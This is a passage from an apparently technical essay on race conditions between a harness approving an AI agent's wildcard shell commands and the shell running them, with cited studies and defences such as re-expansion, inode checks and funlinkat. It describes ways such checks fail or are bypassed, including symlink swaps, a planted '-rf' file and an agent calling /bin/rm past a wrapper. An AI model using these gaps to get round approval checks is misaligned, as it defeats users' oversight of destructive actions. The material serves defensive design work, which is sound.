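actual effects ⊆ estimated effects ⊆ permitted effects,

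where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Such an estimate may include effects that can't happen but never leaves out one that can. For `build/tmp/*.o`, the regular expression could be `build/tmp/[^/]*\.o`, which keeps both the literal prefix and the ending. A user could then allow an agent to delete object files in `build/tmp` without allowing it to delete anything else there. The guarantee still depends on how the analyser models the file system. If `build/tmp` is a link, the regular expression describes the path correctly, but the files are in another directory.

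## How can the matches change between the check and the run?

A match list describes the directory only at the moment the check reads it, whereas a bound on a pattern, such as "object files in `build/tmp`", stays true as files come and go. The shell reads the directory again when it runs the command. The time gap between the two readings may be a few milliseconds if the check is automatic, or several minutes if a person has to approve the command. An error caused by a change during this gap is a kind of race that security researchers call time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU.

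A check's prediction is correct if

match list at the check = match list at the run,

with the same names in the same order. During the gap a file can appear, disappear, or give up its name to another file. The table shows what each change does to a deletion, a copy and an overwrite, when the check has found `a.log` and `b.log`. Here `backup` is an existing directory, and `truncate -s 0` empties every file it receives.

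| Change during the gap | `rm *.log` | `cp *.log backup` | `truncate -s 0 *.log` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c.log` appears | deletes three files | copies `c.log` too, over any older copy in `backup` | empties `c.log` too |
| `b.log` disappears | deletes only `a.log` | leaves `b.log` out of the backup | empties only `a.log` |
| a different file takes the name `b.log` | deletes the new file | copies the new file | empties the new file |

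Even deleting a file between the check and the run can cause data loss. In a directory with three logs, `cp *.log` stops with an error because the last one isn't a directory. If another program deletes one of the three before the command runs, `cp` copies one remaining log over the other.

When a different file takes an old name, the match list stays the same. The prediction is correct by the definition above, yet the command can still destroy something that nobody reviewed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, cover this case in a definition they wrote for AI agents that operate web pages. They write s_c for the state at the check, s_u for the state at the use, and Bind(a, s) for the thing that action a refers to in state s. A vulnerability exists when

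s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

For `rm b.log`, Bind gives whichever file is named `b.log` at that moment. The definition therefore detects when another file has replaced it, which comparing names would miss.

Once the shell has expanded the pattern, `rm` has a fixed list of names, so it ignores a new `c.log` and reports an error if a listed file no longer exists. If another program replaces a listed file such as `b.log` before `rm` reaches it, `rm` deletes the replacement. Directories are riskier because `rm -r` reads their contents only when it reaches them. If `*` matches a directory named `old`, `rm -r *` also deletes files that another program added to `old` after the expansion.

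### A command line that changes its own matches

No other program has to be running for a prediction to fail. Take this line in the example directory:

```
touch c.log; rm *.log
```

A command line can change its own matches. In `touch c.log; rm *.log`, `touch` creates an empty `c.log` if none exists. A check that expands `*.log` before the line starts finds only `a.log` and `b.log`, but the shell runs `touch` before it expands the pattern, and `rm` then deletes three files. The Open Group requires this order for commands separated by semicolons, so the prediction is wrong every time, however fast the check is.

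Other lines produce the other kinds of change:

| Command line | Files that `*.log` matches beforehand | Files that `rm` deletes |
|---|---|---|
| `touch c.log; rm *.log` | `a.log`, `b.log` | `a.log`, `b.log`, `c.log` |
| `mv a.log a.txt; rm *.log` | `a.log`, `b.log` | `b.log` |
| `mv notes.txt b.log; rm *.log` | `a.log`, `b.log` | `a.log` and the former `notes.txt` |
| `tar -xf logs.tar; rm *.log` | `a.log`, `b.log` | both, and any logs that the archive put in the directory |

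In the third line, comparing names reveals no problem because the two names are the ones predicted. But the user has lost the notes as well as both logs.

A check could work out the effect of `touch` or `mv` and adjust its list of matches. For `tar` it would have to read the archive, and for `make; rm *.log` it would have to account for everything the build does. Jing's gate, which denies a whole line if it denies any command in it, presumably has to evaluate `rm *.log` before `touch` has run. A `DEBUG` trap in bash expands the pattern just before `rm` runs, but by the time it blocks the `rm`, the earlier commands have already taken effect.

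Loops behave differently. The Open Group specifies that a shell expands the words after `in` first and then runs the body once for each item. This loop makes a copy of each log:

```
for f in *.log; do cp "$f" "copy-$f"; done
```

If a loop over `*.log` makes copies that also end in `.log`, it doesn't visit the copies, because the shell expands the loop's pattern only once, before the first pass. A check that expands the pattern beforehand therefore gets the right list. But if the loop spends a minute on each of forty files, the shell uses the last name 39 minutes after finding it. The shell expands a pattern inside the loop body again on every pass, so that pattern can match a growing list of files while the loop's own list stays fixed.

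Commands can also run at the same time. In `make & rm *.o`, the `&` runs the build in the background, so the shell expands `*.o` and runs `rm` without waiting for the build to finish. `rm` deletes the object files that exist when the shell expands the pattern, which may include some or none of the new ones. The build then succeeds or fails depending on whether it still needs the deleted files.

Pipelines have the same problem in a less obvious form, and a command that worked in a test can fill the disk when it is run again. In `cat *.log | tee all.log`, `cat` prints the logs and `tee` saves the output in a file. The shell starts both programs without waiting for either. If it expands `*.log` before `tee` creates `all.log`, the file contains the two logs. If `tee` creates the file first, `all.log` is one of the matches, and `cat` may read back the text that `tee` is writing, making the file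 grow until something stops it.

### Builds, editors and a second agent

Other programs change directories all the time. A build writes object files and logs. A file synchroniser such as Dropbox applies a colleague's deletions, or adds a second copy of a file that two people edited at once. Many editors save a document by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, so the same name then refers to a different file.

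Log rotation, which servers use to keep their logs short, can make a command delete the wrong file. Suppose a person approves `rm *.log` to delete yesterday's `a.log`. Before the command runs, the rotation program renames that file to `a.log.1` and creates an empty `a.log`, which the server starts writing to. The command then deletes today's log instead of yesterday's, even though the list of matches hasn't changed.

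The matches can also change partway through a line that uses the same pattern twice. In `cp *.log backup && rm *.log`, `rm` runs only if the copy succeeds, but the shell expands the pattern once for `cp` and again for `rm`. If `c.log` appears while `cp` is working, `rm` deletes it even though it was never copied. This is more likely with a large backup, because the copy takes longer.

Agents increasingly share a directory with other agents. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examines 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code or Kimi Code could start helper agents to work on parts of a programming task. In the median run, at least two helpers were active 52.7% of the time for Claude Code, 23.9% for Codex and 15.6% for Kimi Code. Annotators found 804 coordination failures in 650 of the runs. Of these, 213 (26.5%) involved agents writing to the same or related files at once, and another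 54 involved some other part of the shared environment.

In one run, two Claude Code helpers each deleted and recreated the directory `/tmp/t1` for their own test files. The second helper replaced the first's directory, and the first carried on with the wrong files without noticing. If the first had then run `rm /tmp/t1/*`, it would have deleted the second's files. A check based on the literal prefix would also have allowed the command, because the prefix would have been as expected.

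A replacement can also change only part of a file's contents. In an experiment in *Aegis OS* (2026), three agents added features to `src/lib.rs`, all starting from the same version. When they wrote directly to the shared file, the last agent overwrote the earlier edits and only one of the three features survived, although the pattern `src/*.rs` matched the same file throughout.

These studies show that agents working in parallel interfere with each other's files. They don't show how often this affects wildcard matches, because the failures include every kind of write and the annotators counted them only in runs with parallel work switched on.

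### Someone who changes the files on purpose

Builds and editors change files at times unrelated to the check. An attacker with write permission to the directory can wait for the check to finish and then change the files there. Such permission is common in `/tmp`, in shared project folders and on machines that run code from downloaded packages.

A single new file can change what a command deletes. In the example directory, `rm *` normally deletes three files and leaves the directory `old` in place. Suppose the check allows the command on that basis, and an attacker then creates a file named `-rf`. The shell adds that name to the argument list, and GNU `rm` parses it as an option and also deletes `old` and everything in it.

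An attacker can also swap a directory for a symbolic link. A check may resolve `shared/tmp/*.log` to its real location, find that the user permits deletions there, and allow the command. If the attacker can rename entries in `shared`, they can then move `tmp` aside and replace it with a link to the user's project before the command runs. The shell will expand the pattern in the project instead. Checking the literal prefix, `shared/tmp/`, works well when only ordinary files change, but the prefix's real location can also change between the check and the run.

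Researchers have studied this kind of attack since long before AI agents. As Jiang and colleagues explain, the classic version exploits a program that has more rights than the person using it:

1. A user asks the program to write to a file named `report`. The program calls `access()`, a system function, to ask whether this user may write to it, and the answer is yes.
2. The user replaces `report` with a link to the system's password file.
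3. The program opens `report` and, with its own greater rights, writes to the password file.

A path is a name, so it can refer to a different file a moment after it is checked. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) takes its definition of this race from *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996), which looked for the pattern in program code, where one call checks a name and a separate, later call uses it.

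Later work tried to stop the attack while programs were running. RaceGuard, which Crispin Cowan and colleagues presented in 2001, did this for temporary files. A program would check whether a name was free and then create a file there, and an attacker would put a link at that name in between. RaceGuard made the operating system record the result of the check and stop the program if a file had appeared since. As with the new `c.log`, a file appears after the check, but here an attacker chooses its name.

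Drew Dean and Alan Hu proved in 2004 that no portable program could reliably make the `access()` check safe with the system functions then available. They proposed checking and opening the file many times, so that an attacker would have to win every race. A year later, Nikita Borisov and colleagues defeated this defence with very high probability. They built long chains of directories and links to slow each lookup, and tracked the program's progress by checking when the system had last read a file.

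The attack on Dean and Hu's defence shows why it is risky to rely on a short gap between the check and the run. An attacker who can slow the program down can lengthen the gap, and wildcards make that easy because a directory with a million files takes much longer to expand than one with ten. Preventing the race requires tying the check to the files that the command will use.

Little research on agents deals with this yet. Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and found two about these races, one by Jiang and colleagues and one by Lilienthal and Hong. Neither tests shell patterns. Rashidi describes the common cause as authorisation that is "checked once and trusted forever", and sees the same problem in a flaw in Claude Code, which before version 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the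 project. The comparison is loose, because the code ran before the user's decision and nothing had to change between a check and a run.

### One expansion is not a snapshot

The shell reads the names in a directory in batches, and other programs can change the directory while the shell is still expanding a wildcard.

POSIX allows other programs to add or remove files while a program is reading a directory with `readdir()`, the standard function for the job, according to The Open Group's *readdir, readdir_r*. If another program adds or removes a file after the directory is opened, whether a later call "returns an entry for that file is unspecified", according to the POSIX Programmer's Manual's *READDIR(3P)*. The program gets no warning of the change. The standard's developers considered using an error or signal to indicate that a directory had changed, but rejected the idea.

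The Open Group's *posix_getdents* describes a newer function with a limited guarantee. Each call reads a batch of names and reflects either all of a simultaneous change or none of it. Over a series of calls, it is again unspecified whether a file added or removed during the series appears. Suppose another program renames `b.log` to `z.log` while a shell reads a large directory in several batches. The match list may contain either name, both, or neither, even though the directory always contained exactly one of them.

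Whether a directory listing includes a new file can depend on the operating system version. In 2024 someone reported that Linux had stopped listing files created after a program opened the directory. Wilcox (2024), in *[regression] getdents() does not list entries created after opening the directory*, cited the POSIX wording and called the reporter's test incorrect, though he thought an easy fix would be a nice improvement.

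Directory listings can be less reliable on network drives. *[musl] getdents64 lost direntries with SMB/NFS and buffer size < unknown threshold* describes a program that read a directory on a network drive and deleted each file as it went. Some names never appeared in the listing, so those files weren't deleted. The problem occurred with musl, a small C library that reads 2 KB of names at a time, but not with the more common glibc, which reads 32 KB. One participant pointed out that many file systems lack the data structures to keep a listing stable while the directory changes. POSIX allows a listing to be wrong only about files added or removed during the read, which doesn't cover the loss of other names.

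Bash finishes expanding `*.log` before it starts `rm`, so the command's own deletions don't affect the list of matches. But if a second agent deletes files in the same network directory during the expansion, the list might omit a log that was there throughout.

Patterns that cover several directories make the problem easier to see, because the shell reads the directories one after another. Suppose the project has a second subdirectory, `archive`, and the shell reads it before `old` when it expands `*/*.log`:

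| Move during the expansion | What the match list contains |
|---|---|
| `c.log` goes from `old` to `archive`, after the shell has read `archive` | no `c.log`, though the file existed throughout |
| `c.log` goes from `archive` to `old`, after the shell has read `archive` | `archive/c.log` and `old/c.log`, though there is only one file |

For `rm`, the first case leaves a file undeleted and the second produces an error message. For `cp */*.log backup`, the first case leaves a file out of the backup. The longer the expansion takes, the more time there is for such moves. The pattern `/*/*/*/*/*` took about 17 seconds to expand in the earlier example, so the shell's information about the first directory would be about 17 seconds old when `rm` started.

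### When the agent looks first

Agents often do their own checking. An agent runs `ls *.log`, gets `a.log` and `b.log`, decides that neither matters, and runs `rm *.log`. This gap begins with the agent's `ls`, well before the harness's check. If `c.log` appears between the `ls` and the check, the harness may correctly expand the pattern to three files and allow the deletion, even though the agent had considered only two.

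The gap between the check and the run lasts at least as long as the model takes to produce its next command. It can be far longer, because the output of `ls` stays in the conversation and the agent may rely on it twenty commands later. By then, the agent's own commands may have changed the directory's contents.

Lilienthal and Hong built a set of test tasks, TOCTOU-Bench, around this kind of sequence. They started from 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a collection in which an agent handles banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. They removed tasks designed to test hidden malicious instructions and tasks that needed only one tool call, which left 66. They labelled 56 of these vulnerable because one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on it not having changed.

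The label means that a change could spoil the task, whether or not one did. Under the same rule, nearly every `ls` followed by `rm` would get the label.

They tested three defences with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | rewords the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later | vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 of 66 |
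| State integrity monitoring | looks for risky pairs of tool calls and halts the agent | caught 14% of the vulnerable plans |
| Tool fusing | combines a risky pair into one call | the average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three defences in place, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight to about five of the 66 tasks. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 plans that Lilienthal and Hong labelled vulnerable by hand, which would be 83%. It probably counts only the cases that the monitor caught, because 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs, and the fall is weak evidence of how many races the defences would prevent.

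The shorter gap is the more useful result. The model spent most of the 1.70 seconds reading one call's output and writing the next call, and combining the calls removed that step. A harness could also combine `ls` and `rm`, but then the agent could not review the list before deleting the files.

### How likely is a change?

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Assume that new files matching the pattern appear at random, independently of one another, at an average rate r. Divide a gap of length t into n short slices. The chance of a new file in one slice is about rt/n, so the chance that none appears in any slice is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt), and therefore

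chance of at least one new match = 1 − exp(−rt).

To use the formula for human approval, we need to know how long people take to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers approved or refused actions that an agent proposed. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with a short description of the action, 23.4 seconds with the exact arguments, and 38.6 seconds with a full log of the agent's earlier actions.

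At a rate of one new matching file per minute, the model gives these results:

| Time gap | Example | Chance of a new match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | a fast automatic check | 0.02% |
| 1.7 seconds | two tool calls in TOCTOU-Bench | 2.8% |
| 16.3 seconds | approval with a short description | 24% |
| 30 seconds | approval after a brief look at the files | 39% |
| 38.6 seconds | approval with a full log | 47% |
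| 5 minutes | approval by someone who was away from the desk | 99% |

The volunteers took longer with the full log but made better decisions, approving 32.5% of the unsafe actions compared with 55.0% with the short description. Showing a person the match list would probably help in a similar way, but the list may go out of date while they read it. The volunteers were judging emails, documents and purchases in an experiment, so people approving shell commands at work may well be faster or slower.

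However, files rarely appear at random. Suppose a build runs once an hour and writes 60 object files in ten seconds. The average rate for `*.o` is still one a minute, so the model gives a 39% chance of a new match during a 30-second gap. But the gap overlaps the build only if it starts during the build or less than 30 seconds before it. That is 40 seconds in every 3,600, or about 1.1%. When they overlap, dozens of files may appear at once.

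Changes also tend to come when the agent is busy. If an agent starts a build in the background and then asks to delete `*.o`, the average rate of change over the hour doesn't reliably predict whether the matches will change before the command runs. The formula doesn't apply to an attacker who waits for the check to finish, because the attacker chooses when the change happens.

The formula covers only new files. Deletions and replacements have separate rates, and a temporary file that is created and deleted between the check and the run doesn't change the final list. The formula also gives every change equal weight. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) separates changes that make an action unsafe from those that leave it safe. In its example, an agent is about to put a copy of some data into use. The action is still safe if the audit record gains a new entry, but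 not if a validation fails.

When a person approves a wildcard command such as `rm *.log`, they may mean to delete every log or only the files they checked. If they wanted every log gone, deleting the new `c.log` is correct, and stopping to ask would be a nuisance. If they had looked at `a.log` and `b.log` and decided they could do without those two, deleting `c.log` is a mistake.

When a change does matter, an earlier check may not help. Zheng and colleagues tested a program that read a database record, checked it and then wrote to it in a separate step, while another program made a change between the check and the write. The write was unsafe in 45.5% of 3,520 trials, the same share as for a program that didn't check.

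## Can the approved list be exactly what runs?

A check helps only if it is linked to the action that follows. For wildcards, a harness can make this link in several ways, such as reading the directory again or starting the program itself with the names it has approved.

Suppose a person sees that `*.log` matches `a.log` and `b.log`, and approves `rm *.log`. The directory then changes before `rm` starts. The table shows what happens under each method:

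| What the harness does after approval | `c.log` appears | `b.log` disappears | a different file takes the name `b.log` |
|---|---|---|---|
| expands the pattern again and compares the names | stops, if the change came before the second look | stops, if the change came before the second look | deletes the new file |
| runs the approved names instead of the pattern | leaves `c.log` alone | deletes `a.log` and reports an error for `b.log` | deletes the new file |
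| compares the argument list when `rm` starts | stops | stops | deletes the new file |
| runs the approved names and compares each file's identity | leaves `c.log` alone | deletes `a.log` and reports an error for `b.log` | stops, except for a change at the last moment |

### Expanding the pattern a second time

The simplest remedy is to keep the approved list, expand the pattern again just before the run, and ask for approval again if the names or their order have changed. This shortens the gap from the half-minute a person spends reviewing the list to the few milliseconds between the second expansion and the shell's own. With one new log a minute, the chance of a new match under the earlier model is 39% in 30 seconds and 0.02% in 10 milliseconds.

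The 39% doesn't go away, though. It becomes the chance that the harness has to ask the person again, and the list may change again while they answer. If each answer takes time t and new files arrive at rate r, a round passes without a change with probability exp(−rt), so on average

number of questions = 1 / exp(−rt) = exp(rt).

That is about 1.6 questions per command if the user takes 30 seconds to answer, and 148 if they take five minutes. A harness could skip the question when the program is `rm` and the only change is that a file has disappeared, since deleting fewer files than approved does no harm. It couldn't skip it for `cp *.log`, because if one of three logs disappears, the command overwrites a file instead of failing with an error.

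A second look also can't help with `touch c.log; rm *.log`, because the shell creates `c.log` after both looks.

### Running the names instead of the pattern

The harness can instead rewrite the command so that the shell has nothing left to expand:

```
rm './a.log' './b.log'
```

The single quotes stop the shell from interpreting spaces, wildcards or dollar signs in a file name. If a name itself contains a single quote, the harness has to close the quotes, add an escaped quote and open them again, so `it's.log` becomes `'./it'\''s.log'`. The `./` in front prevents `rm` from treating a file named `-rf` as an option, which quoting alone would not do.

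A new `c.log` is no longer deleted. The rewritten command also keeps the number and order of the names constant, and these determine what `cp` and `mv` overwrite. If `cp *.log` had three matches and one of them disappears, `cp` still receives three names and stops with an error. The person should see the rewritten command instead of the pattern, because the rewritten command is what will run.

Naming a directory doesn't fix its contents, so `rm -r './old'` can still delete files that nobody listed.

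A long list can exceed Linux's 128 KiB limit on a single argument, because many harnesses pass the whole command to `bash -c` as one argument. A 20-character name takes 25 bytes with its quotes, `./` and a space, so about 5,200 names fit. The original pattern could pass roughly 72,000 such names to `rm`. The harness can avoid the limit by giving bash the command in a file.

Substitution can also keep a command line from doing what it was meant to do. An agent that runs `tar -xf logs.tar; rm *.log` may be trying to delete the logs it has just unpacked, but a list made before `tar` runs leaves them out. To include them, the harness has to make its list when the shell gets to `rm`.

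### Checking a command when the shell reaches it

PaSh-JIT, described in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization* (Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues, 2022), already pauses a shell in this way. It makes shell scripts faster by running parts of them in parallel. To do this, it has to determine which files each part reads and writes, and the script's text often doesn't name them. The paper's example script downloads an archive of books, unpacks it and counts the words in each file, so those files don't exist when the script starts.

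PaSh-JIT therefore decides as the script runs:

1. Before the script starts, it inserts a call to its own engine before each part that it might speed up.
2. The user's ordinary shell runs the altered script until it reaches one of these calls.
3. The engine saves the shell's state, including its variables, options and last exit status, and sends the state and the next part of the script to a compiler.
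4. The compiler expands the words with their current values and tries to produce a parallel version.
5. The engine restores the shell's state and runs the parallel version, or the original if the compiler failed.

A check could take the compiler's place. For `touch c.log; rm *.log`, it would process `touch` first. After `touch` ran, it would expand `*.log` to three names and could request approval for all three. Kallas and colleagues found that PaSh-JIT behaved identically to bash on 406 of 408 applicable tests from the POSIX test suite, which is good evidence that a harness can interrupt a shell repeatedly without breaking scripts.

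The precedent is weaker for wildcards. PaSh-JIT's expansion code handles most uses of variables, plain tildes and quotation marks in under 300 lines of Python, but it doesn't handle filename patterns. Kallas and colleagues considered keeping a second bash process in the same state and asking it to expand each word. They judged this correct but too slow for a system meant to speed up scripts. The delay would probably be acceptable for a check that handles a few commands a minute.

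When PaSh-JIT can't expand a word, it runs the original command and loses only some speed. A check that can't expand a word must instead ask the user or refuse to run the command.

Before PaSh-JIT starts a new part of a script, it waits for any earlier part it put in the background that uses the same files. This is worth copying in a check, which could refuse to expand `*.o` while a background `make` is still running. The check can't do this inside a pipeline, so `cat *.log | tee all.log` remains a race.

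A refusal this late can leave a job half done, and a person may have to answer several questions about one line. If the check only looks at the match list and then lets the shell continue, the shell expands the pattern again and may match different files. To prevent this, the check should replace the pattern with the approved names at the same moment.

### Reading the argument list as the program starts

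A harness can wait for the shell to expand the wildcards instead of predicting the result. By the time `rm` starts, the operating system has the exact argument list. A check at this point doesn't require the shell's version, options or permissions, because the list already reflects them.

The easiest way to enforce the approved list is to put a small program called `rm` in a directory that the shell searches first. It receives the names, compares them with the approved list and starts the real `rm` if they match. An agent can bypass it by typing `/bin/rm *.log`. The operating system offers methods that are harder to bypass. On Linux, a tracing program can pause a new program after the system has copied its arguments and before its first instruction runs. On macOS, security software that Apple has authorised can read a program's arguments and refuse to let it start.

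If `c.log` has appeared since the approval, the argument list has three names instead of two, and the check can stop the command. It can catch a missing file in the same way. Some cases need more care:

- In `for f in *.log; do rm "$f"; done`, `rm` starts once for each file. The check has to test whether each name is on the approved list, not whether the whole lists are equal. The same applies to `xargs`.
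- The shell carries out some actions itself. With `echo done > *.log`, bash opens and empties the file without starting any program, so the check never runs.
- As with Jing's gate, a rule that depends on whether the command used a wildcard needs a record from before the expansion.
- Blocking `rm` doesn't stop the shell, which carries on with whatever follows the next semicolon. The harness usually has to end the whole command line.

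A short gap remains between the start of `rm` and each deletion. It hardly matters for two files, but `rm` can take minutes to work through a large directory on a network drive.

### ShellPlan, which does without the shell

The shell reads the directory again only because the harness gives it the pattern. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, presents a harness component called ShellPlan that never passes a command to a shell. It reads the command once, expands any patterns itself and starts the programs directly. For `wc -l *.log`, which counts the lines in each log, it works as follows:

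1. ShellPlan turns the text into a plan with the program `wc` and the words `-l` and `*.log`.
2. It checks the plan against the user's policy. The program, its options and any redirections must be acceptable. The plan still contains the pattern at this stage.
3. It expands `*.log` to `a.log` and `b.log`.
4. It checks the expanded arguments, and confirms that the program file is outside the project, where the agent can't have replaced it.
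5. It starts `wc` with `-l`, `a.log` and `b.log` through `execve`, the system function that runs a program with a given argument list.

The check in step 4 matters because the number of matches can change what a program does. `uniq` removes repeated lines, and if it receives two file names, it writes the result over the second file. `uniq *.log` is therefore harmless if only one log matches, but it overwrites the second log if two match. ShellPlan permits `uniq` at most one file name and applies that limit again after expansion. It also rejects the `-o` option of `sort`, which writes to a file, even if the option comes from the name of a matching file.

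If a variable contains a wildcard, ShellPlan stops instead of expanding it, so every pattern it expands is visible in the command's text.

Li proves that no part of the command text reaches a shell, and that every program ShellPlan starts directly either has passed the checks or is one of a fixed set of read-only test commands. The proof relies on ShellPlan's code starting approved programs in only one place, after the final check. Nested commands, as in `$(...)`, also start there, so the proof holds at any depth of nesting.

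ShellPlan still has to imitate bash's expansion, which is error-prone, as discussed in an earlier section, but mistakes have milder consequences here. If ShellPlan expands a pattern wrongly, the command may give the wrong result, but the program still receives the list that ShellPlan checked. When a separate check makes the same mistake, the shell gives the program a different list from the one approved.

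ShellPlan has also imitated bash well so far. Li compared it with bash 5.2 on commands from 48 recorded agent sessions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that agents try to fix. All 343 comparisons matched byte for byte in output, error messages and exit status. On a separate collection, NL2Bash, 407 of the 434 commands that ShellPlan accepted matched exactly. One gave a clearly wrong result, printing `test=` where bash printed `test=hello world`, because a command inside `$(...)` didn't receive the pipeline's input. These figures cover all accepted commands, not only those with wildcards, and assume bash's default options.

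ShellPlan pays for this accuracy by accepting fewer commands:

| Source of the commands | Accepted by ShellPlan |
|---|---|
| Read-only steps on SWE-bench Verified | 343 of 456 (75.2%) |
| Read-only steps by the agent OpenHands | 0 of 108 |
| NL2Bash | 434 of 1,523 (28.5%) |

The 343 accepted steps and the 343 comparisons are separate counts that match by coincidence. The figure for OpenHands is zero because every command in those sessions started with `cd /workspace/` and the name of the project, and ShellPlan doesn't support `cd`. Across both sets of sessions, `cd` and `nl`, a program that numbers lines, accounted for 198 of the 221 read-only steps that ShellPlan didn't accept. Li suggests tracking the current directory and adding rules for `nl`, which seems realistic.

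The results have little bearing on deletion, because ShellPlan has detailed rules for about 20 programs, such as `cat`, `grep` and `sort`, and `rm` isn't one of them. If a user permits another program, ShellPlan still runs exactly the arguments it checked, but Li's proof no longer limits which files that program changes.

Li also tested ShellPlan against a race. In 1,000 rounds, another program kept switching a directory `d` between a real directory and a link to a place outside the project, while ShellPlan ran `echo pwn > d/fN.txt` with a different number for N each time. No round wrote outside the project, but most of them ended in a crash:

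| Outcome | Rounds |
|---|---|
| wrote the file inside the project | 83 |
| reported an error in the path | 145 |
| sent the command for approval | 16 |
| rejected the path when opening the file | 15 |
| stopped on an error that the code didn't handle | 741 |

Only the 15 rejections clearly come from the safeguard designed for this attack. A crash is safe only if nothing retries the command with weaker checks. The test also swaps the directory of a redirection, not a file that matches a wildcard.

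The order of ShellPlan's steps is a drawback for a person who approves commands, because the policy check in step 2 comes before the expansion in step 3. Someone who saw the plan at step 2 would see `*.log` rather than the file names, and a `c.log` created a moment later would be included. The later check applies general rules and doesn't compare the expanded list with the files the person had in mind.

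A harness could instead wait until after step 4 to show the person the expanded list and ask for approval, then start the program with that same list if they agree. No new name can enter the list while they decide. This seems best for a command such as `rm *.log`.

Jing's gate offers another way to avoid the second expansion. Besides shell commands, it accepts structured requests that give an operation and the full path of each file. The agent has to name the files itself, so there is no pattern to expand.

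### The same name and the same file

A fixed list of names doesn't protect a new file that has taken an old name. To detect the new file, the harness has to record which file each name refers to. Unix identifies a file by a device number for the file system and an inode number for the file's record in it. After log rotation, for example, the new `a.log` has a different inode number from the old one.

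Jing ties each approval to the operation, the device and inode of each file, the paths, the full argument list and a digest of the content. A digest is a short code computed from a file's bytes, and it changes if the bytes change. The gate accepts an approval only once, and only if all of these still match.

Jing arrived at this design after weaker versions failed. According to Jing's earlier paper, the first compared only a digest of the request, so an agent could get a script approved, change it and then run it. A later version compared the script's bytes but blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making approvals single-use raised that to 100%. The component that runs the command now also records that the approval has been used, so a failure elsewhere can't make a used approval valid again.

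The content digest is too strict for some files. If a server adds a line to `a.log` every second, the digest keeps changing, and an approval to delete the log would be out of date within a second. For logs and temporary files, comparing the device and inode is probably enough. A digest makes more sense for a script about to run, or a document a person has read before deciding.

Inode numbers have a weakness too, because a file system can reuse a deleted file's number for a new file. The harness can prevent this by keeping each approved file open. According to FreeBSD's *UNLINK(2)*, the system doesn't reclaim a deleted file's resources while a process still has it open, so its number stays in use. This works for dozens of files, but a process can often have only about a thousand open at once.

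Looking up an approval also takes time, about 19 milliseconds in Jing's system with 10,000 past approvals on record and 218 milliseconds with 100,000. The harness should look up the approval first and compare the files last, so that the lookup doesn't add to the time between the comparison and the command.

Claude Code's file tools apply a related test. According to Anthropic, when a tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location that the permission check approved. This catches a directory that someone has replaced with a link. As documented, the test compares locations, so it wouldn't detect a different file at the same path. The documentation describes the test only for the file tools, not for shell commands such as `rm *.log`.

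### Why deletion leaves a last gap

Reading and overwriting are easier to secure than deletion. A program can open a file, check it, and then read or change it through the same connection, called a file descriptor. If another file takes the name in the meantime, the descriptor still refers to the original. For redirections, ShellPlan opens the target without emptying it, confirms that it is an ordinary file with only one name, and then replaces the contents through the same descriptor.

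Deletion works differently because it removes a name from a directory. The standard function, `unlink`, takes a path and looks it up again. Even if a program has the right file open, another program can put a new file under that name just before the call. Somers (2018), in *[capsicum] unlinkfd* writes that "there's no way to ensure that the directory entry you remove" belongs to the intended file.

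Douglas (2015), in *Add AT_EMPTY_PATH ability to unlinkat() and renameat() for direct use of fds*, described the best workaround available on Linux:

1. Get the current path of the open file from the system.
2. Open the directory that contains it.
3. Look up the name there and compare its device and inode with those of the open file.
4. If they match, delete the name.

Another program can still swap the file between the comparison and the deletion. The extra steps add little time. Douglas measured a 6% slowdown for deletions in a library that uses a similar workaround. He asked for a way to delete a file by its descriptor alone, which Windows already allows. Others in the discussion objected that a Unix file can have several names, so the descriptor wouldn't always identify which one to remove. They preferred a function that takes both the name and the descriptor.

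FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, added such a function, `funlinkat`, in version 13.0. It deletes a name only if the name still refers to the file that the program has open, and otherwise returns an error. Zaborski's code (2019, *svn commit*) makes the comparison inside the system's deletion routine while holding locks on the directory and the file, so no other program can change the name between the comparison and the deletion. An ordinary `unlink` uses the same routine but skips the comparison.

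A harness could open `a.log` and `b.log`, show them to the person and, after approval, pass each name and its open file descriptor to `funlinkat` for deletion. A new `c.log` would not be deleted. If `b.log` had disappeared or been replaced by a different file, the call would fail. The function checks the file's identity, not its content, so it would still delete a file that someone had edited in place since the approval. It protects only programs that call it. Zaborski's change added it to the system and the C library but did not alter `rm`, so the harness would have to delete the files itself.

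Linux has no finished equivalent. *Kernel Features*, UAPI Group's list of ideas for the Linux kernel, includes an in-progress function called `unlinkat2` that would take the directory, the name and the open file. For now, a Linux harness can compare each file with the approved one immediately before deleting it. The gap between the check and the deletion is usually microseconds, so a build or an editor will rarely change the file in that time, but an attacker can keep trying.

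## Can the effects be reviewed before they become permanent?

Approving a list of names determines only which names a program receives. That is nearly enough to predict what `rm` will delete, but the arguments of `make clean` or `sh ./build.sh` show little about which files will change. With staging, the shell expands the pattern and the program runs, but its file changes go to a separate layer until someone accepts them. A person can then review the actual deletions from `rm *.log`, rather than a prediction, while the real files are still in place.

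### `rm *.log` in an overlay

Staging often relies on an overlay, also known as a union file system, which combines two layers into one view. OverlayFS, the version built into Linux, only reads from the lower layer and puts every change in the upper one. Suppose a harness uses the example directory as the lower layer and an empty directory as the upper one. `rm *.log` then works as follows:

1. The shell reads the names in the combined view. The upper layer is empty, so these are the real names.
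2. The shell expands `*.log` to `a.log` and `b.log` and starts `rm` with them.
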